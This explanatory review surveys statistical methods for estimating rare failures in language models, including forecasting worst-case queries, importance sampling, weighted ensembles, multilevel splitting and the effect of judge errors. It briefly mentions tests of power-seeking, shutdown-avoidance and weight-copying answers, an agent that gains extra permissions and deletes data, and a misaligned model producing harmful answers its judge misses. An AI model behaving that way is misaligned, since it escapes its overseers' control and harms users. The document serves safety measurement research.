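In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics in dangerous chemistry and biology. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, on two Claude models and their base versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

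They compared the straight-line fit with a log-normal fit, which treats all the scores as normally distributed and uses their mean and standard deviation. The log-normal fit's average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. Underestimates are the more dangerous error here. The log-normal fit did not improve much with more test queries, because most of them are ordinary ones that provide little information about the extremes. In forecasts of the share of queries above a given risk, its error grew from 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude as the test went from 100 to 1,000 queries, while the straight line's error fell from 0.84 to 0.76.

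Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which can be computed from a model's token probabilities in a single pass. But a harmful answer can be worded in many ways. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query and searched them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would fail more than half the time. However, sampling 100 answers to each of 1,000 queries produces 100,000 answers, as many as in the deployment that the team wants to forecast.

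They also tried the method on misaligned actions, using 100,000 system prompts and multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying model weights elsewhere. Across all questions, the average error in estimating the worst prompt's probability of a misaligned answer was 0.05, against 0.12 for the log-normal fit. The advantage was smaller on the questions that mattered most, where no test prompt had made the model more likely than not to choose the misaligned answer. On those, the error was 0.14, against 0.18 for the log-normal fit.

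A forecast can also help plan a search. Jones and colleagues had to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many attack queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Using the forecasts, they picked the better option 63% of the time, whereas always making the more common choice would have been right 54% of the time. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time.

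These forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source, as they did in these experiments. Real attackers change their queries in response to what works, and users find new things to do with a model. Since an innocuous rewording can raise a query's risk a thousandfold, even a modest change in how people phrase their requests could make a forecast inaccurate. No one has checked these forecasts at the scale of a real deployment, with billions of queries.

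### Ten thousand answers to the same question

Angell and colleagues measured what safety tests miss when they check only one answer per question. They put 313 harmful questions, without jailbreaks, to five models trained to refuse such requests. For each question, they collected each model's most likely answer and then 10,000 randomly sampled answers. A small judge model decided which answers were harmful.

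| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one try | Questions with a harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe after one try but differ by ten percentage points after 10,000 tries. However, the experiment required more than three million answers per model, and a question with a one-in-a-million chance of failure would still usually show no failures.

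### Sampling from a model that fails more often

*Importance sampling* cuts this cost by taking answers from a second model, which researchers have made more prone to the failure, and then correcting for the difference. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the sampling model gives it, the estimate from $N$ answers is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

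where $h$ is 1 if the judge calls the answer a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio $p/q$ is the answer's *weight*. An answer that the sampling model gives 1,000 times as often as the original counts for a thousandth of a failure.

For example, suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 answers and the sampling model once in ten, and every failure is exactly 1,000 times as likely under the sampling model. The team samples 500 answers from the sampling model and finds about 50 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.001, so the estimated failure rate is $50 \times 0.001/500$, or one in 10,000. The standard error is about 13% of the estimate. With 500 answers from the original model, the team would see no failures 95% of the time, and it would need about 550,000 answers to match the precision.

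The estimate is right on average as long as the sampling model can produce every failure that the original model can. The team needs the exact probability of each answer under both models. Angell and colleagues also need the original model's weights to build the sampling model, so an outside auditor usually couldn't use their method on a commercial model.

With 500 to 1,000 answers per question, the method's estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers, so it needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts, and helped more where these were rarer. However, a benchmark of 10,000 answers couldn't have revealed a much larger reduction, and it is imprecise itself. If it gives a rate of one in 1,000, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. Some estimates for single questions are as low as a few in a trillion, which no feasible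 number of ordinary answers could confirm.

These per-question estimates are what Jones and colleagues' forecasts need as input, so the two methods fit together. Angell and colleagues made a forecast of their own from the formula

$$P(\text{worst of } n \text{ queries exceeds } \tau) = 1 - F(\tau)^n$$

where $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries with a failure probability of at most $\tau$. They estimated it on 30% of their 7,725 rewritten questions and predicted the rest well. A random split puts rewrites of the same question on both sides, though, which makes the prediction easier. If a team simply counts test queries to get $F$, the formula also gives zero for any threshold that no test query exceeded. That is the case for which the straight-line fit is useful.

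### When the sampling model misses a kind of failure

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate when a model has several ways to fail. Suppose the original model fails in 10 out of 100,000 answers. In 2 of them it complies with a harmful request straight away, and in the other 8 it refuses and then complies anyway. The sampling model no longer tends to refuse, so it complies straight away in 10% of its answers but refuses and then complies in only 1 out of 100,000.

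The team samples 500 answers and gets about 50 blunt failures with a weight of 0.0002 each, which give an estimate of 2 in 100,000. It has only a 0.5% chance of drawing a failure of the other kind. That failure would have a weight of 8 and raise the estimate to 1.6%, 160 times the true rate. Averaged over many repetitions, the estimate equals the true rate, but 199 teams out of 200 would report about a fifth of it.

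Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts. In relative terms, the variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)}{\mu^2} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the true rate and $r$ the share of the sampling model's answers that are failures. The term $\chi^2$ measures how far its mix of failures departs from the original's, and is zero if the two mixes match. In the first example $\chi^2$ is zero and the standard error is 13% of the rate. In the second, $r$ is about the same but $\chi^2$ is 6,400, and the standard error is 11 times the rate.

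The team can't see this in its data. The 50 failures it drew all have the same weight, so the estimate looks precise. Yang and colleagues warn that the usual diagnostic, the effective sample size, can't detect this problem because it uses only the answers the team drew. Angell and colleagues blend the original model into the sampling model so that every answer remains possible. This makes the estimate correct on average over repeated runs, but a single run can still miss failures. In the example, even if the team took a tenth of its 500 answers directly from the original model, it would have less than a 1% chance of drawing the second kind of failure.

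Long outputs make the weights harder to control, because each weight is a product of probability ratios, one for each token. If the sampling model gives each token of a 200-token failure just 5% more probability than the original does, the weight is about 1/17,000. An agent's transcript can run to thousands of tokens, and small mismatches would compound. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't reason before answering. They outline an extension to conversations, which would also require a model of how users reply.

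### Training the sampling model without any failures

Angell and colleagues used examples of the target behaviour to build and choose their sampling model, but a team that has never seen the failure has no such examples. Yang and colleagues instead train the sampling model in rounds to increase some measurable sign of the failure, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty gets stronger when the weights become too uneven.

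They tested this on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could calculate, some as rare as one in a billion. In most of these events, a chosen token appeared somewhere in a short text generated by GPT-2 Small or a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model. To calculate the true probability, they went through ordinary texts and, at each step, added the probability that the model would produce the token next, stopping if it appeared. Even texts without the token therefore contributed to the estimate. If the probability is one in a billion at each of 50 steps, a text contributes 50 billionths.

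For events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation used for training. On GPT-2 Small, with only 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That margin is wide, but a team could still distinguish a failure that happens once in a million answers from one that happens once in a billion.

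The training signal in these tests was the probability of the target token itself, but a signal this good is seldom available for real failures. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data. The team could train the sampling model to issue delete commands, since every failure of this kind includes one. Harmless deletions would waste some samples but cause no other problems. If an agent could also destroy data by overwriting it, a signal based on delete commands would miss those failures, and the estimate would probably be too low for the same reason as in the earlier example with two kinds of failure.

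### Copying the promising answers

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model without using a second one. They start many answers and pause at intervals to sort the unfinished ones into groups. They then copy answers in groups with few, drop some from crowded groups, and divide each group's total weight among the answers now in it.

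Suppose 100 unfinished answers have a weight of 0.01 each, and two of them look as if they might turn harmful. The method continues 50 answers from those two, with a weight of 0.0004 each, and 50 from the other 98, with a weight of 0.0196 each. If 5 of the first 50 end in failure and none of the others do, the estimate is $5 \times 0.0004$, or 0.2%. The estimate is right on average however the team groups the answers, but good groups make it less variable. Liu and colleagues got the best results by grouping on the model's activations early in the answer and on the judge's score later.

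The improvement over ordinary sampling was small. In one test, a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories produced a toxic story about 1.2 times in 100,000. With 14,336 stories per run, the best version's estimates had a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000, which is larger than the rate itself. Ordinary sampling would have had a standard deviation of 2.9 in 100,000, so it would need about twice as many stories to match the best version. Angell and colleagues' method did worse than ordinary sampling on this test, with a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000. The averages over 40 runs were within a few per cent of the reference value, but that value is based on about 13 toxic stories in a million and is uncertain by more than a quarter.

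On Llama-3.1-8B, the new method's estimates were closer to the reference than those from Angell and colleagues' method for three types of harmful request. However, two of those types had failure rates above 2%, high enough that 1,024 ordinary answers would have given an estimate about as precise.

Liu and colleagues' method has its clearest advantage over Angell and colleagues' when the definition of a failure changes. After sampling, Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for a toxic story, which raised the true rate from 4 to 29 in 100,000. From the existing stories, their method gave an estimate of 28.5 and Angell and colleagues' gave 12, because the sampling model had concentrated on stories that were toxic under the old definition. If experts still disagree about what counts as deception, the team will probably want to rescore old samples this way.

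### Breaking a rare event into steps

A related method, *multilevel splitting*, treats a rare event as a series of more likely ones. If $L_1, L_2, \dots, L_K$ are rising thresholds on some score $s$, and the last of them defines the failure, then

$$P(s \ge L_K) = P(s \ge L_1)\,P(s \ge L_2 \mid s \ge L_1)\cdots P(s \ge L_K \mid s \ge L_{K-1})$$

The method splits a one-in-a-billion event into nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, it discards the cases below the threshold, copies the rest and varies the copies.

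*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) searches over activations instead of text. It estimates how often random inputs make a chosen token the language model's top prediction, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Earlier methods that searched for suitable text often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Activations are easier to search because a program can change them a little at a time. But the activations come from a statistical model of typical activations, and some may not correspond to any possible text. If the statistical model is wrong about extreme activations, the estimate will be wrong too.

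The tests used models with one, two and four layers, so they say little about current systems. They do show that the choice of method depends on which errors a team most wants to avoid. Parulekar and Liu score an estimate $p$ of a true probability $q$ with the loss

$$B = \int_q^p \frac{t-q}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

where a small $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. With $\alpha$ at 1.5, being ten times too high costs about the same as being ten times too low. With $\alpha$ at 2, an estimate that is ten times too low costs almost five times as much as one that is ten times too high. Their method beat the best earlier one on two of the three models when both errors counted about equally, and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted for much more, the earlier method could win, because it tended to overestimate.

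Dorman and colleagues use another technique from physics. They repeatedly cut a text at some point, let the model write a new ending, and keep or reject the result according to a rule that favours unusual texts. They illustrate it by estimating how often a small story-writing model produces text that is hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on their own events, it never produced an event with a probability below about one in 100,000.

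### When the judge errs more often than the model

Yang and colleagues' token events and Parulekar and Liu's top predictions have exact definitions that a program can check. Harmful or deceptive answers do not, so estimates of those depend on an automatic judge. A judge with recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$ reports a rate of

$$r\mu + f(1-\mu)$$

If the true failure rate $\mu$ is one in a million and the false positive rate $f$ is one in 10,000, the reported rate is about 100 times too high, and more samples won't fix this. The team could measure $f$ and subtract it, but measuring $f$ to within one in a million would take about 100 million hand-checked answers.

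False flags by the judge could inflate the high figures for repeated sampling. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of questions would have at least one false flag after 10,000 tries. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge is more accurate than this. Even if every flag on Olmo's answers was false and the errors were spread evenly over the questions, the judge's false positive rate would be only about one in 50,000. The same rate on Llama-3.1-8B's answers would account for about 18 of its 74 percentage points. This is only a rough check, because a judge may make more mistakes on one model's wording than on another's. The agreement between importance sampling and ordinary sampling does not rule out false flags either, since the same judge scored both.

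Importance sampling can magnify a judge's mistakes. In the first worked example, the sampling model gives harmless answers slightly less often than the original model does, so each harmless answer has a weight of about 1.1. If the judge wrongly flags one of the 500 answers, that mistake adds $1.1/500$, or 0.22%, to an estimate that should be 0.01%.

People can correct this by reading the flagged answers, starting with those that have the largest weights. In the example, they would have about 50 to read, and the false one would come first. Ordinary sampling would give them more to read. At a true rate of one in a million, ten million answers would contain about ten real failures and roughly 1,000 false flags, which is still feasible to check.

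Failures that the judge misses are harder to correct for. Angell and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful answers that a judge doesn't recognise. If people read a random sample of 3,000 answers that the judge passed and find nothing, the judge could still be missing one failure in 1,000 answers, which is 1,000 times the rate the team is trying to measure.
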